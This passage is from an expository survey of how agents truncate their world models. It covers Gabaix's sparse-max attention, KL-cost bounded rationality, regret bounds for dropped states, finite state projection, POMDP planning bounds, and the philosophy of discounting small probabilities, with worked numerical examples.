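Suppose, for example, that k = 0.04. A variable with V = 0.25 then gets an attention of 1 − 0.04/0.25 = 0.84, while one with V = 0.04 gets 1 − 1 = 0, so the agent leaves it out of its model. If the curvature is 1, V is the square of the typical shift in the best action, so these two variables typically shift it by 0.5 and 0.2. The agent therefore ignores any variable that would typically shift its best action by 0.2 or less.

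The relevance threshold is thus V = k. It is a kind of impact threshold, since V combines how much a variable moves with how much the movement matters. It also limits the size of the truncated model, because every kept variable has a V above k. If k = 0.04 and the Vs of ten thousand variables add up to 1, the agent keeps fewer than 1/0.04 = 25 of them.

The agent also responds too weakly to the variables it keeps. In the example, it responds to the more important variable only 84 per cent as strongly as it should. Gabaix connects this with the psychological finding that people often start from a default value and adjust it too little.

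### How the shape of the cost decides what disappears

The zero in the formula depends on an assumption about the penalty for attention. With a linear penalty, even the first small amount of attention adds a penalty of k per unit and reduces the loss by V per unit. If V is no more than k, that attention brings no net gain, so the agent gives none.

The cost could also be fixed, at k for seeing a variable in full and zero for ignoring it. The agent loses V/2 by ignoring the variable, so it keeps the variable only if V is at least 2k. Under a quadratic cost of k × m², the cost is close to zero when m is small, and the solution is m = V / (V + 2k), which is zero only when V is zero. The table shows all three cost functions with k = 0.04.

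| Importance V | Linear cost | Fixed cost | Quadratic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0.11 |
| 0.04 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 0.06 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.43 |
| 0.10 | 0.60 | 1 | 0.56 |
| 0.25 | 0.84 | 1 | 0.76 |

Gabaix recommends the linear cost because it is the only one of the three that both drops variables and avoids sudden jumps. With a fixed cost, attention jumps from 0 to 1 as V passes 0.08, and a consumer's demand would jump too. In general problems, a fixed cost also makes the calculation very hard, since n variables can be kept or dropped in 2ⁿ combinations. These are good reasons for an economist to prefer the linear cost, but they aren't evidence that attention in minds or machines has a linear cost. Gabaix acknowledges that no experiment has measured the exact shape of the attention function.

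Gabaix cites two field studies that find partial attention. In the study by Chetty, Looney and Kroft, people gave taxes a weight of about 0.35, and in the one by Allcott and Wozny, car buyers gave petrol prices a weight of 0.72. A third study, also of car buyers, by Busse, Knittel and Zettelmeyer, could not reject a weight of 1. These averages cannot distinguish a linear cost from a fixed one, because the average weight would also be 0.35 if 35 per cent of shoppers attended fully to a tax and the others ignored it. Gabaix proves that in simple quadratic problems, a population of keep-or-drop agents with a suitable spread of fixed costs behaves on average exactly like a single agent with partial attention.

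### A consumer who ignores the interest rate

*Behavioral Macroeconomics Via Sparse Dynamic Programming* (Gabaix, 2023) extends the method to sequences of decisions. Its main example is a consumer who decides each year how much to spend and how much to save. The full model has three variables: wealth, income and the interest rate. In the default model only wealth varies, and the consumer knows to spend a steady amount that wealth and income can sustain.

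The consumer then considers adding each missing variable. For small fluctuations this takes only a local calculation around the default, and the consumer never has to solve the three-variable problem. Let the *shift* be the amount by which a typical movement in a variable changes the best level of spending, and let κ be the cost of attention expressed in the same units. The formula for attention becomes

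m = max(1 − (κ / shift)², 0)

In Gabaix's numerical example, wealth equals two years' spending and the average interest rate is 5 per cent. The rate typically departs from its average by 0.8 percentage points, and income by about a fifth of a year's spending. Income shocks last much longer than interest-rate shocks. Under his formulas, a typical change in the interest rate shifts spending by about 2 per cent, and a typical change in income shifts it by about 9.5 per cent. A consumer whose κ is above 0.02 therefore ignores the interest rate, but still attends to income until κ is close to 0.1. At κ = 0.05, attention to income is 1 − (0.05/0.095)², or about 0.72, and attention to the interest rate is zero.

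The same consumer would start to watch the interest rate if it became much more volatile, as in a hyperinflation, or if they were buying a house. So the threshold depends on both the variable and the decision.

A variable can also cross the threshold merely because time passes. Gabaix describes a worker who earns 100 in each of 40 periods and then 80 in each of 20 periods of retirement, with no interest and no initial savings. A fully attentive worker spends 93.3 in every period. Retirement lowers income by a total of 400. Starting from the first period, the worker must cut spending by 400/60, or 6.7 per period, to make up for this. If the worker saves nothing for the first 20 periods, the required cut rises to 400/40, or 10 per period.

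If the worker ignores anything that would change spending by less than 10, they leave retirement out of the model until period 20. Spending then falls from 100 to 90 over the rest of the working years and drops to 85 at retirement. The worker already knew about the loss of income but left it out of the plan while a small cut in spending would have been enough.

Surveys fit this pattern to some extent. Gabaix cites one in which 23 per cent of people aged 18 to 29, and 51 per cent of those aged 45 to 59, said they had worked out how much they needed to save for retirement. He accepts that whether people save too late is still controversial. Models with rational consumers can also produce falling spending late in life if they add limits on borrowing, uncertain income, or cheaper shopping after retirement.

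### A rare state that the formula misses

Gabaix proves that the quadratic loss is exact when utility is quadratic in the action and linear or quadratic in the variables. Otherwise it is an approximation, calculated near the default, that holds for small departures from it. A rare disaster is a large departure, and the harm it does may be unrelated to the curvature of utility near the default.

The pavement robot illustrates this, with invented numbers. Let x be 0 on ordinary days and 1 on days with black ice, which happens on one day in 10,000. The robot chooses how much to slow down, on a scale where the best reduction on ice is 1. For small errors, the loss is half the square of the error, so the curvature is 1. But if the robot slows by less than 0.5 on an icy day, it slides into traffic, and the loss is 10,000.

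The variance of x is about 0.0001. Since b and c are both 1, V is also about 0.0001, or 1/400 of the 0.04 threshold. The robot therefore drops the ice from its model and never slows down. Its true expected loss per day is 0.0001 × (10,000 + 0.5), or about 1.00, compared with a penalty of 0.04 for full attention.

If the loss from a slide were ten million instead of 10,000, the mistake would be a thousand times worse, but V would stay the same because the slide lies outside the region where Gabaix measures the curvature. For this variable, V is almost equal to the probability of ice, so the supposed impact threshold works as a probability cutoff of about 4 per cent.

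In Gabaix's later paper, the agent can set its attention after seeing x. The formula then uses x² instead of the variance, so on an icy day V is 1 and attention is 0.96. The robot slows by 0.96 and stays on the pavement. However, it has to check for ice every day to know when to attend to it, and avoiding such checks was one reason for dropping the variable. V also still omits the 10,000, so if the robot had to slow by at least 0.97 to stay safe, it would calculate the same attention and slide.

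A planner could replace V/2 with the true expected loss from ignoring the variable. In this example, it would compare 1.00 with 0.04 and keep ice in its model. But it would then need information about what happens far from the default, much as the risk-weighted particle filter needed information about the danger of each fault. Some philosophers would also say that a sufficiently small probability deserves no attention, whatever the stakes.

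Correlated variables can each fall below the threshold and still matter together. Suppose ten variables each shift the best action by 0.2, so that each has a V of 0.04 and drops out. If they vary independently, ignoring all ten loses 10 × 0.02 = 0.2 on average. If they always rise and fall together, they shift the action by 2, and ignoring them loses 2²/2 = 2. The 2014 formula includes the correlations and would give the ten variables nearly full attention. The 2023 version is applied to one variable at a time, a simplification that Gabaix calls inessential. This is harmless when the variables are independent, but when they move together it still drops all ten, and the loss is ten times as large as in the independent case.

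The agent's errors also depend on how the problem is described. In another of Gabaix's examples, an agent predicts real wage growth, which is money wage growth minus inflation. Say both are 5 per cent, so that real wages do not grow. An agent with an attention of 0.9 to money wages and 0.4 to inflation predicts growth of 4.5 − 2 = 2.5 per cent. If the agent is instead given real wage growth and inflation as the two variables, it can ignore inflation without error. Gabaix considers this sensitivity to description a merit, because people do make such mistakes about inflation. He offers the sparse max as a model of how people behave, and it may describe them well even where it would be a bad rule for a robot to follow.

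### A rule that never reaches zero

Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, also subtract a cost from expected utility, but their solution has no threshold. Their agent starts with a probability Q(x) of choosing each option x, which represents its habits or prior knowledge. Deliberation changes this into a new probability P(x), and the agent pays for the change. It maximises

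Σ P(x) × U(x) − (1/α) × Σ P(x) × log(P(x) / Q(x))

The first sum is expected utility, and the second is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. A larger α means a smaller penalty for deliberation.

Ortega and colleagues derive this cost from a model of search. An agent that samples at random from a large set until it hits a target subset needs 1/p attempts on average, where p is the subset's share of the set. They require the cost to depend continuously on p, to rise as p falls, and to add up when the agent narrows its search in stages. Only a multiple of −log p satisfies all three conditions, so halving the target subset always adds the same amount to the cost.

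The best solution is

P(x) = Q(x) × exp(α × U(x)) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose three options have utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0 and are equally likely beforehand. With α = 4, their new probabilities are about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. With α = 20, the second falls to about 0.00005 and the third to about 0.000000002. An option reaches zero only in the limit of infinite α, unless it started there. If the prior leaves an option out, no amount of deliberation brings it back, but a prior of just 0.001 is enough for the best option to recover. Against a single rival whose utility is lower by 1, it reaches even odds when α is about 6.9.

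This rule can save work without truncating the set of options. The agent draws an option from its prior and accepts it with probability exp(α × (U(x) − U*)), where U* is the highest utility available. If it rejects the option, it draws again. In the example with α = 4, it always accepts the best option, accepts the middle one 14 per cent of the time and the worst 2 per cent of the time, and needs 2.6 draws on average. With a million options that had the same three utilities in the same proportions, it would still need an average of 2.6 draws. It would leave nearly all of the options unexamined, but chance would determine which.

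The economist Christopher Sims proposed a related model, in which an agent gives up some utility for the information it takes in. Gabaix points out that in the basic quadratic problem, Sims's agent reduces its response to every variable by the same fraction. A consumer who behaved this way would react too weakly to both income and the interest rate, but would not ignore either.

Keeping every option's probability above zero does not by itself solve the problem of the icy pavement. The probabilities P(x) depend on the utilities of the robot's options. If the robot calculated those utilities from a truncated model without ice, it would lower the probability of the wrong option. However, Ortega and colleagues also apply the formula to events outside the agent's control, using a negative α for an agent that distrusts its model and expects bad luck. Each event's probability then increases with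 the damage it would do.

Ice has a probability of 0.0001 and, for a robot that does not slow down, a utility of about −10,000. With α = −0.001, the weight of ice grows by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and the robot plans as if the chance of ice were 69 per cent. With α = −0.0005, it plans as if the chance were 1.5 per cent. The robot still considers the disaster under either setting, but halving α changes the planning probability by a factor of almost 50, and the theory provides no way to determine which value is right.

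Both approaches also leave open how to account for the computation the agent uses to set its attention. Ortega and colleagues object that an agent that tries to include this computation in its planning creates a new and usually harder problem, which also takes computation to solve. Gabaix avoids this regress by having his agent solve the simpler quadratic problem.

### Dividing a fixed capacity

An agent often has a fixed amount of memory but no obvious way to choose k, the penalty per unit of attention. In the sparse max, a limit on total attention determines k, which is the value at which the chosen amounts of attention add up to the limit. Suppose two variables have Vs of 0.25 and 0.10, and the agent has one unit of attention to divide. Then k is about 0.071, and the variables get 0.71 and 0.29. A third important variable would raise k, and the weakest of the three might drop out. So the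 same variable can be worth keeping in one agent's model and not in another's, depending on how important the other variables are.

The plan itself also takes up memory that the model could use. In *Memory Allocation in Resource-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Tamborski and Abel (2025) gave a simulated agent 500 units of memory to divide between a model of its world and a plan based on that model. Each unit of the model stored one *transition*, a record of what a particular action did in a particular state. Each unit of the plan stored one node in a tree of possible futures, which the agent built with Monte Carlo tree search.

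The agent had to cross a small grid with four goals. Farther goals gave larger rewards, from 0.2 to 0.8, and each step subtracted 0.01, so the total reward could range from −1 to 0.65. The agent saw a stream of recorded transitions once, kept a random selection that fitted its model memory, and planned once from that selection. Tamborski and Abel tried different splits of the agent's memory and averaged the results over 20 runs for each split.

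Performance rose and then fell as the plan's share of memory grew, peaking near an even split. An agent with a tiny plan couldn't look far enough ahead to reach any goal, while one with a tiny model had room for a long plan but no longer remembered how the parts of the route connected. The curves were lopsided, which Tamborski and Abel interpret as a hint that the plan may need more memory than the model. When the recordings included many random movements, the agent wasted memory on useless transitions and sometimes lost part of every route. It always got the worst possible score when the recordings contained only random movements.

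The even split is unlikely to be a general rule. This agent kept transitions at random. An agent that could recognise the useful ones would need less memory for its model, so the best split would presumably give more memory to the plan. The agent also planned only once, so it could never recover from a missing transition.

A second experiment in the same paper had a different best split. The agent learned in an endless grid where two kinds of object swapped their rewards every 150,000 steps. It divided its network between a permanent part, for knowledge that stays useful, and a transient part, for the current situation. It earned a reward of about 0.2 per step with half of the network permanent, and about 0.3 with a tenth permanent. With no permanent part it earned slightly less than with a tenth, but the difference was within the margin of error. With a much larger network the agent earned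 about 0.3 at every split, so the division mattered only when memory was scarce.

In *Learning telic-controllable state representations*, Amir, Langdon and Tiomkin (2024) study a trade-off between the detail of a model and the complexity of the policy that uses it. They define a *telic state* as a group of possible courses of experience that are equally good for the agent's goal. The agent treats two courses as equally good if their chances of success differ by no more than ε, which makes ε a threshold of relevance. Raising ε gives fewer, broader states.

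The agent also has a limit, δ, on how much it can change its policy in one step. Amir and colleagues measure the change by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Ortega and colleagues use to measure the resources that deliberation uses. A set of telic states is *controllable* if the agent can reach every one of them from its default policy in a finite number of steps, each within δ.

In their example, an agent moves at random along a line and wants to finish in a region around 2 while avoiding one around −2. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 1 bit, three telic states are enough: likely to reach the good region, likely to reach the bad one, and about equally likely to reach either. The agent can reach all three states. When the good region moves to 2.5, the agent can no longer reach it with a single permitted change of policy, and the model has no closer state to aim for. Their algorithm then adds an intermediate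 state at the edge of what the agent can reach. Once the agent adopts the policy for that state, the good region is within reach again.

The example illustrates the method but only weakly supports its numbers. The intermediate policy moves the agent an average of 1.37 units per step, which would carry it about 41 units over the task's 30 steps, far past a region at 2.5. The argument for adding the intermediate state does not depend on those figures. If the threshold were based on payoff alone, the agent would have no reason to keep that state, because it needs the state only as a step towards its goal.

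## How much can the dropped states cost?

A relevance threshold determines which states go into a truncated model, but it doesn't by itself limit regret. With a cutoff of 0.15, the pavement robot's regret has no upper limit, because a slide could be arbitrarily bad. To bound its regret, an agent needs to know how likely it is to meet the dropped states and how good or bad they could be, but not what they are.

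### A single decision

For each action a, let M(a) be its expected cost in the truncated model and F(a) its expected cost in the full model. The difference, H(a) = F(a) − M(a), is the cost that truncation hides. Suppose H(a) lies between 0 and d for every action. The agent picks x, the action with the lowest M, while the best action is y. Then

regret = F(x) − F(y)

= [M(x) − M(y)] + [H(x) − H(y)]

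≤ 0 + d

The agent chose x because it has the lowest M, so M(x) − M(y) cannot be positive. H(x) − H(y) is largest when truncation hides d for x and nothing for y.

When a slide costs 1,000 and the cutoff is 0.15, truncation hides a cost of 100 for the fast trip and 20 for the slow one. So d is 100, and the regret of 75 is within the limit. The middle line of the proof gives the regret exactly. The hidden costs differ by 80 and the fast trip's cost is 5 lower in the model, so the regret is 80 − 5 = 75.

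A hidden cost, however large, doesn't change which action is best if every action shares it. If truncation hid a cost of 1,000 from both trips, the robot would underestimate each trip's cost by 1,000 but still choose the better trip. In general, if every action's hidden cost lies between l and u, regret is at most u − l. Dearden and Boutilier's limit on the loss per step comes from the same subtraction.

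The agent can also use such limits before it acts. Suppose the robot knows that a slide costs at most 40. The fast trip then costs between 10 and 14, and the slow trip between 15 and 15.8. These intervals don't overlap, so the robot should go fast whatever a slide costs, up to 40. If a slide might cost up to 1,000, the intervals are 10 to 110 and 15 to 35. These overlap, so the robot needs to find out more.

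Finding d can be hard because a threshold applies to one outcome at a time, while d covers all of them together. A planner that drops 10,000 outcomes from an action, each with an impact just under 0.01, may ignore a total impact of almost 100. A probability cutoff gives no value for d unless something also limits the stakes.

### Many decisions

In a longer plan, the agent could leave the kept states at any step. Let e be the highest probability of leaving in any one step, and let g be the discount factor, by which the agent multiplies value one step away. The planner doesn't know the values of the outside states, but it may know the best and worst values that any state could have. It can then evaluate a policy twice, first assigning the worst value to every outside state and then the best. The policy's true value lies between the two results.

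Let w be the width of this interval, as a share of the whole range of values. At each step the agent leaves with probability e, which puts the whole range in doubt, or stays with probability 1 − e and faces the same uncertainty again. Everything after the step is discounted once, so

w = g × [e + (1 − e) × w]

which gives

w = g × e / (1 − g × (1 − e))

The interval is narrower than this if the chance of leaving is sometimes lower than e. With g = 0.99 and e = 0.001, w is 0.00099 / 0.01099, or about 9 per cent. The chance of leaving at some point within 1,000 steps is much higher, at 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent, but most of those exits come so late that discounting gives the remaining future almost no weight.

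A more patient agent can lose more by dropping states. The table shows w for several discount factors g, with 1/(1 − g) as a rough measure of how many steps ahead the agent cares about.

| Discount factor g | Steps that count | Width if e = 0.001 | Width if e = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.9% | 0.09% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 9% | 1% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 50% | 9% |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 | 91% | 50% |

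For small e, the width depends almost entirely on the product of e and the number of steps that count. When that product is 0.1, the width is about 9 per cent of the range, and when the product is 1, the width is half the range.

Suppose an agent follows a plan with a fixed length and no discounting, leaves the reduced set of states with probability 0.001 per step, and never comes back. It spends an average of 4.9 steps outside the set in a 100-step plan and 18.8 in a 200-step plan. Doubling the length nearly quadruples the loss because the agent has twice as many chances to leave and, on average, twice as many steps left when it does.

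These intervals also limit regret. If an agent picks the policy with the highest worst-case value, its regret is at most the width of the best policy's interval, but that interval may be wide because the best policy may pass through the dropped states. Suppose a robot has kept only a long corridor and finds a policy that almost never leaves it. That policy's e is tiny, but the robot never discovers a shortcut through the next room. The 9 per cent limits the robot's regret only if the best policy also rarely leaves the kept states.

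The agent could instead pick the policy with the highest best-case value. No other policy can be worth more than that, so the regret is at most the gap between the chosen policy's best-case and worst-case values, which the agent can calculate. But a policy that leads to unexplored states has a high best case simply because the agent knows nothing bad about them.

The formula can also overstate the loss, because it assumes the agent could lose the entire range of values each time it enters a dropped state. If the agent can replan from any dropped state, it may lose only some time and take a detour, so the planner can use that smaller range. The planner needs the full range if the dropped states may include a dead end.

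### Finite state projection

A method from chemistry measures the missing probability directly and needs no assumed limit per step. Munsky and Khammash (2006) developed it in *The finite state projection algorithm* to predict reactions inside cells, where a few molecules can determine what happens next. A state in their model is a count of each kind of molecule. The counts may have no upper limit, so there can be infinitely many states. The method doesn't choose actions, but a planner evaluating a fixed policy has to solve the same kind of prediction problem.

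The probabilities of all the states, listed in a vector P, change over time according to

dP/dt = A × P

where the matrix A contains the rates of the reactions. Munsky and Khammash keep a finite set of states and delete every row and column of A that belongs to another state. Probability still drains out of the kept states through reactions that lead outside, but none returns. *A stochastic vs deterministic perspective on the timing of cellular events* describes this as merging all the outside states into one and removing every transition back. The result is a catch-all state that nothing can leave, like OUT in the envelope method.

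Munsky and Khammash don't rescale what is left. If the kept probabilities add up to 0.98 at the end, the missing 0.02 shows how far the answer could be wrong. They prove two things about it:

- Adding states to the kept set never lowers the computed probability of a state already in it.
- The true probability of each kept state is at least the computed one, and exceeds it by no more than the total missing probability.

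Both follow because the calculation counts only histories that stay within the kept states throughout. It omits any history that leaves those states and returns, so the computed probability can be too low but never too high.

The algorithm starts with a few states, a final time and a tolerance. It computes the probability of each state at the final time and adds them up. If the total falls short of 1 by more than the tolerance, it adds the states that one more reaction can reach and tries again.

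Munsky and Khammash's main example is a genetic switch in the bacterium *E. coli* that controls whether the cell grows hair-like structures for attaching to its host. The gene has four configurations, and the number of molecules of PapI, a regulatory protein, has no upper limit. With a tolerance of one in a million, their algorithm needed only the 124 states with 0 to 30 PapI molecules. They counted a cell as switched on if it had at least 20 molecules after ten seconds, and calculated that the probability of this was between 1.376 and 1.383 in 10,000. Five batches of 100,000 random simulations gave estimates from 0.9 to 1.8 in 10,000.

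However, the guarantee is only about probability, so, like a probability cutoff, it allows a prediction to leave out a rare event no matter how much damage the event would do. To get a limit on expected loss, a planner has to multiply the missing probability by the worst possible loss.

The algorithm also assumes that some finite set of states holds nearly all the probability until the final time. MacNamara, Burrage and Sidje (2007), in *An improved finite state projection algorithm*, give a counterexample in which a population grows from i to i + 1 at a rate of i² per second. The average waiting times are 1, 1/4, 1/9 seconds and so on, and this infinite series adds up to only about 1.64 seconds, so the population passes every finite size in a finite time. As MacNamara and colleagues enlarged the kept set, the probability it retained levelled off at about 0.7 for a final time of one second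 and below 0.0001 for ten seconds, so no finite set would have met a strict tolerance.

Munsky and Khammash had dismissed such cases as impossible in biology, and MacNamara and colleagues agree that physically reasonable models should be finite. A user can find out whether a suitable set exists by running the algorithm and seeing whether it stops.

MacNamara and colleagues also change which states they keep as the probability moves. They control the total error by letting the missing probability grow only in proportion to the time elapsed. In a preliminary test on an enzyme reaction, this took 91 seconds, compared with more than 200 for the original method. *Methods in quantitative biology*, a review of more recent practice, describes repeatedly adding and removing states to find a set that is accurate and takes little computation.

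### When the agent cannot see its state

When an agent has to infer its state from noisy observations, its planner usually builds a tree of possible futures that branches on each action and each observation that might follow. The full tree is far too big, so most planners sample parts of it. Of two standard planners, POMCP is guaranteed to find the best action only as planning time goes to infinity, and DESPOT's guarantee holds only with a certain probability.

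Barenboim and Indelman (2023), in *Online POMDP Planning with Anytime Deterministic Optimality Guarantees*, derive limits that hold with certainty at any moment during planning. Their planner keeps some states and observations and sets the probability of the others to zero. As in finite state projection, it doesn't rescale the remainder, so the missing probability stays visible. The highest possible value of a policy is then

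value of the kept paths + Σ (probability lost at step t) × (best value still obtainable from step t)

and the lowest possible value uses the worst obtainable value instead. Suppose, for illustration, that a plan has three steps and each pays between −1 and 1. The kept paths hold 0.9 of the probability at the first step and 0.8 at the other two, and contribute 1.2 to the expected total. The 0.1 that was missing from the beginning could earn anything from −3 to 3, and the 0.1 lost before the second step anything from −2 to 2. Together they could add or subtract 0.5, so the true value is between 0.7 and 1.7.

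The planner can calculate these limits from the kept paths alone, and it can choose those paths in any way, since the limits don't depend on fair sampling. It can get a similar interval for the optimal value of each action available now by taking the best action at every branch. If the top of one action's interval is below the bottom of another's, the planner can permanently discard the first action. When a single action remains, it can stop, even if most of the tree is unexplored. *Open-loop POMDP Simplification and Safe Skipping of Replanning with Formal Performance Guarantees* (2026) applies the same test to another kind of simplified plan, which the planner refines when the intervals overlap and acts on when they don't.

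Barenboim and Indelman's planner narrows the intervals efficiently by exploring the action with the highest upper limit, then the observation with the widest gap between its limits. They prove that this kind of search reaches the optimal value in finite time. The optimality guarantee in the original conference paper covered only dropped observations, but their April 2025 version extends it to dropped states.

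The proofs assume that states, actions and observations are discrete, that the plan has a finite length, and that the planner knows the probability of every starting state, transition and observation. A simulator that only generates samples isn't enough, because the planner needs the exact probability of each path it finds.

Barenboim and Indelman compared POMCP with a version that uses the limits only for the final choice and another that also uses them to guide the search. These are the average rewards when planning 15 steps ahead:

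| Problem | POMCP | Limits for the final choice | Limits for search and choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | −5.59 | −1.05 | 1.53 |
| Rock Sample | 5.69 | 7.86 | 8.50 |
| Baby | −12.49 | −12.13 | −11.97 |
| Navigate to Goal | 68.45 | 62.37 | 61.21 |

Limits can be valid and still be too far apart to help the agent choose. The limits helped a lot in Tiger, a small problem in which the agent listens for a tiger before choosing a door, but made little difference in Baby and made the result worse in Navigate to Goal. Barenboim and Indelman attribute the worse result to a cautious search that considers the best and worst cases and may help only after a long time. In a separate test with five-step plans, the limits did not improve the result in Laser Tag, the largest problem.

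### What competence requires

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) start from an agent that performs well and ask what it must have learned. The agent can pursue many goals, each a sequence of up to n sub-goals, such as reaching one place and then another. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The paper proves that someone who saw only the agent's choices could work out the probabilities that govern its environment.

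Their method gives the agent goals that it can satisfy in either of two incompatible ways, so its first action shows which way it expects to be more likely to succeed. Suppose the pavement robot can succeed either by sliding on at most r of its next 100 fast trips or by sliding on more than r. A competent robot picks the first alternative if r is 50 and the second if r is 2. It will switch when r is close to 10, which shows that it slides on about one trip in ten. The robot may have no explicit record of that number, but its policy depends on it.

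If P is the true probability of a transition, the error in the recovered probability is at most

√( 2 × P × (1 − P) / ((n − 1) × (1 − δ)) )

So the recovered model becomes more accurate as the agent masters longer goals or fails less often. But the error can be large relative to P when P is small. The table applies the formula to an optimal agent (δ = 0).

| True probability | Largest error if n = 101 | n needed to rule out an estimate of zero |
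|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.042 | 20 |
| 0.01 | 0.014 | 200 |
| 0.001 | 0.0045 | 2,000 |

The theorem therefore does not rule out a policy that treats a one-in-a-thousand transition as impossible, for an agent that handles goals of about 100 steps. Richens and colleagues remark that agents with short horizons, or agents that sometimes fail, need only learn a sparse model of the more common transitions. In the earlier calculation, too, a small chance of leaving the kept states became serious only when the agent looked far enough ahead that an exit was likely.

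A *myopic* agent is the extreme case: it cares only about what happens immediately after its next action. Richens and colleagues prove that even if such an agent is optimal, we can learn nothing about the transition probabilities from its choices. The agent may know these probabilities, but it doesn't need them to choose optimally.

A test of the method used a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. The trained agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average, and the average error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, as in the theorem. But the environment was tiny, and the theorem covers only environments that the agent observes fully, where every state can be reached from every other and the probabilities never change. The theorem also shows only that the policy contains the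 information, not that the agent uses it to plan.

The theorem measures an agent by how often it succeeds and counts all failures the same, so it doesn't show that omitting rare transitions does little harm. A robot that arrives late and a robot that slides into traffic have each missed one goal. If δ is 0.01, the agent may ignore a hazard that causes fewer than one attempt in a hundred to fail, however much damage the hazard does. The sparse model that Richens and colleagues describe may therefore suit an agent whose failures are all about equally bad, but be dangerous if some failures are much worse than others.

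### When the agent has to learn its model

When an agent has to learn its model from limited data, a larger model can be less accurate than a smaller one, contrary to what has been assumed so far. In *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study a type of learned model that compresses each observation, such as a camera image, into a list of k numbers. Given this list and an action, the model predicts the list for the next observation. The agent plans by searching for a sequence of actions whose predicted outcome is close to the list for its goal.

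Here the agent truncates its model by choosing k, the number of *dimensions*. Cui and colleagues imagine a table of how often each observation follows another after a given action. Singular value decomposition splits this table into separate patterns, each with a strength. The researchers prove that, in a simplified form of the training, the best model with k dimensions captures the k strongest patterns. The *approximation error* is the sum of the squared strengths of the patterns the model leaves out. If the strengths are 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, a model with two dimensions has an error of 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.05, and one with three has an error of 0.01.

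More dimensions also allow the model to fit accidents of the data it has seen. This *sampling error* tends to grow with k and to shrink as the agent collects more data. Planning regret is limited by an expression that contains

√(approximation error + sampling error)

so the limit can be high when k is too small and also when it is too large. A model that predicts every detail of the raw observation is the extreme case, with no approximation error and the largest sampling error.

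The limit for a plan of T steps is about T times the limit for one step. It grows more slowly than the loss in the 200-step example above because Cui and colleagues measure regret by the chance of reaching the goal at the end, whereas the loss in that example is summed over every step spent outside.

The result describes the trade-off more clearly than the actual regret. The final limit includes a constant that can't be reduced by adding data or changing k. For plans of more than one step, the proof also holds only if every action has a single certain outcome, which excludes the pavement robot's random slide. The table of observations contains no costs, so the strength of a pattern doesn't depend on what is at stake.

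In one of two experiments by Cui and colleagues, an agent steered a point across a plane using observations padded with irrelevant and random features. A model that predicted compressed observations and one that predicted raw observations did about equally well on short, easy tasks. When the agent needed about 25 planning steps and the noise was strong, it succeeded noticeably more often with the model that predicted compressed observations. Dropping detail helped because much of it was unpredictable and irrelevant to the task.

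In the other experiment, a simulated pushing task, they combined the internal representations from two layers of a neural network. As a control, they duplicated a single layer, which doubled the number of dimensions without adding information. The table shows how often the agent succeeded.

| Representation | Horizon 25 | Horizon 50 | Horizon 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 12 | 64.0% | 24.7% | 6.7% |
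| Layer 12, duplicated | 68.0% | 23.3% | 8.0% |
| Layers 6 and 12 | 74.7% | 33.3% | 14.0% |

Duplicating the layer made little difference, but adding a different layer helped at every horizon, so the content of the extra dimensions mattered more than their number. Neither experiment varied k widely while holding everything else fixed, so they don't show which size is best or how sharply performance falls on either side of it. At the longest horizon, the agent failed in 86 per cent of its attempts even with the best combination of layers.

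## Is it ever rational to ignore an improbable state?

The agents described so far drop states because keeping them would take memory, time or data. Some philosophers make the stronger claim, called *probability discounting*, that a rational agent may, or even must, treat a small enough probability as zero even when considering it would take no resources. An agent could instead hold that an improbable state matters but isn't worth the computation. Two agents with these different reasons could use the same probability cutoff and always make the same choices, but an objection to one reason might not apply to the other.

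### The case for discounting

The idea of ignoring improbable states goes back to the *St Petersburg game*, which the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed in 1713. In its modern form, a player flips a fair coin until it lands heads and wins 2ⁿ dollars if that takes n flips. The chance of needing exactly n flips is 1/2ⁿ, so each possible number of flips adds 1/2ⁿ × 2ⁿ, or one dollar, to the expected winnings. The number of flips has no upper limit, so the expected winnings are infinite, and an agent that maximises expected money would pay any price to play. Bernoulli remarked that no sensible person would pay even 20 coins. He proposed that cases with a very small probability be "neglected and counted for nulls".

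His successors disagreed about which probabilities are small enough to ignore. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, reports that the naturalist Buffon set the cutoff at 1 in 10,000, his estimate of a 56-year-old man's chance of dying within a day, which he thought reasonable people ignore. Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768 on similar grounds. The philosopher Bradley Monton, who revived the view in 2019, suggests about 1 in 2 quadrillion. Each possible number of flips whose probability is above the cutoff adds one dollar to the game's expected value, so the game is worth about $13 with Buffon's cutoff, $17 with Condorcet's and $50 with Monton's.

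Nicolaus's cousin Daniel Bernoulli proposed another solution, that each extra dollar is worth less to someone who already has many. But the puzzle returns if the prize doesn't lose value in this way, which may be true of days of life. Discounting small probabilities works for any prize.

Monton thinks that rational agents must discount small probabilities, though each person may choose the cutoff within reason. Nicholas J. J. Smith, in *Is Evaluative Compositionality a Requirement of Rationality?* (2014), defends the weaker view that rational agents may discount them. He uses discounting to assign a definite value to the Pasadena game, which is related to the St Petersburg game and has no single value under expected utility theory.

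Risk analysts have a similar rule, the *de minimis principle*, which lets a regulator ignore a sufficiently small risk. Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020), in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, review attempts to say how small. Any exact number looks arbitrary, because nobody can explain why a lifetime risk of 1 in a million is negligible and one of 1.00001 in a million is not. Ignoring whatever science can't detect works no better, because it can mean treating equally dangerous substances differently. Suppose three substances each add 0.5 percentage points to the risk of death, from starting levels of almost zero, 1 per cent and 10 per cent. Investigators could identify the victims where the starting level was almost zero, but at 10 per cent they couldn't distinguish the extra deaths from random variation.

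Someone who defends ignoring states below a probability cutoff can accept that the cutoff is vague. A harder problem for this view is that the same danger can fall above or below the cutoff depending on how someone describes it.

### Dividing a disaster into pieces

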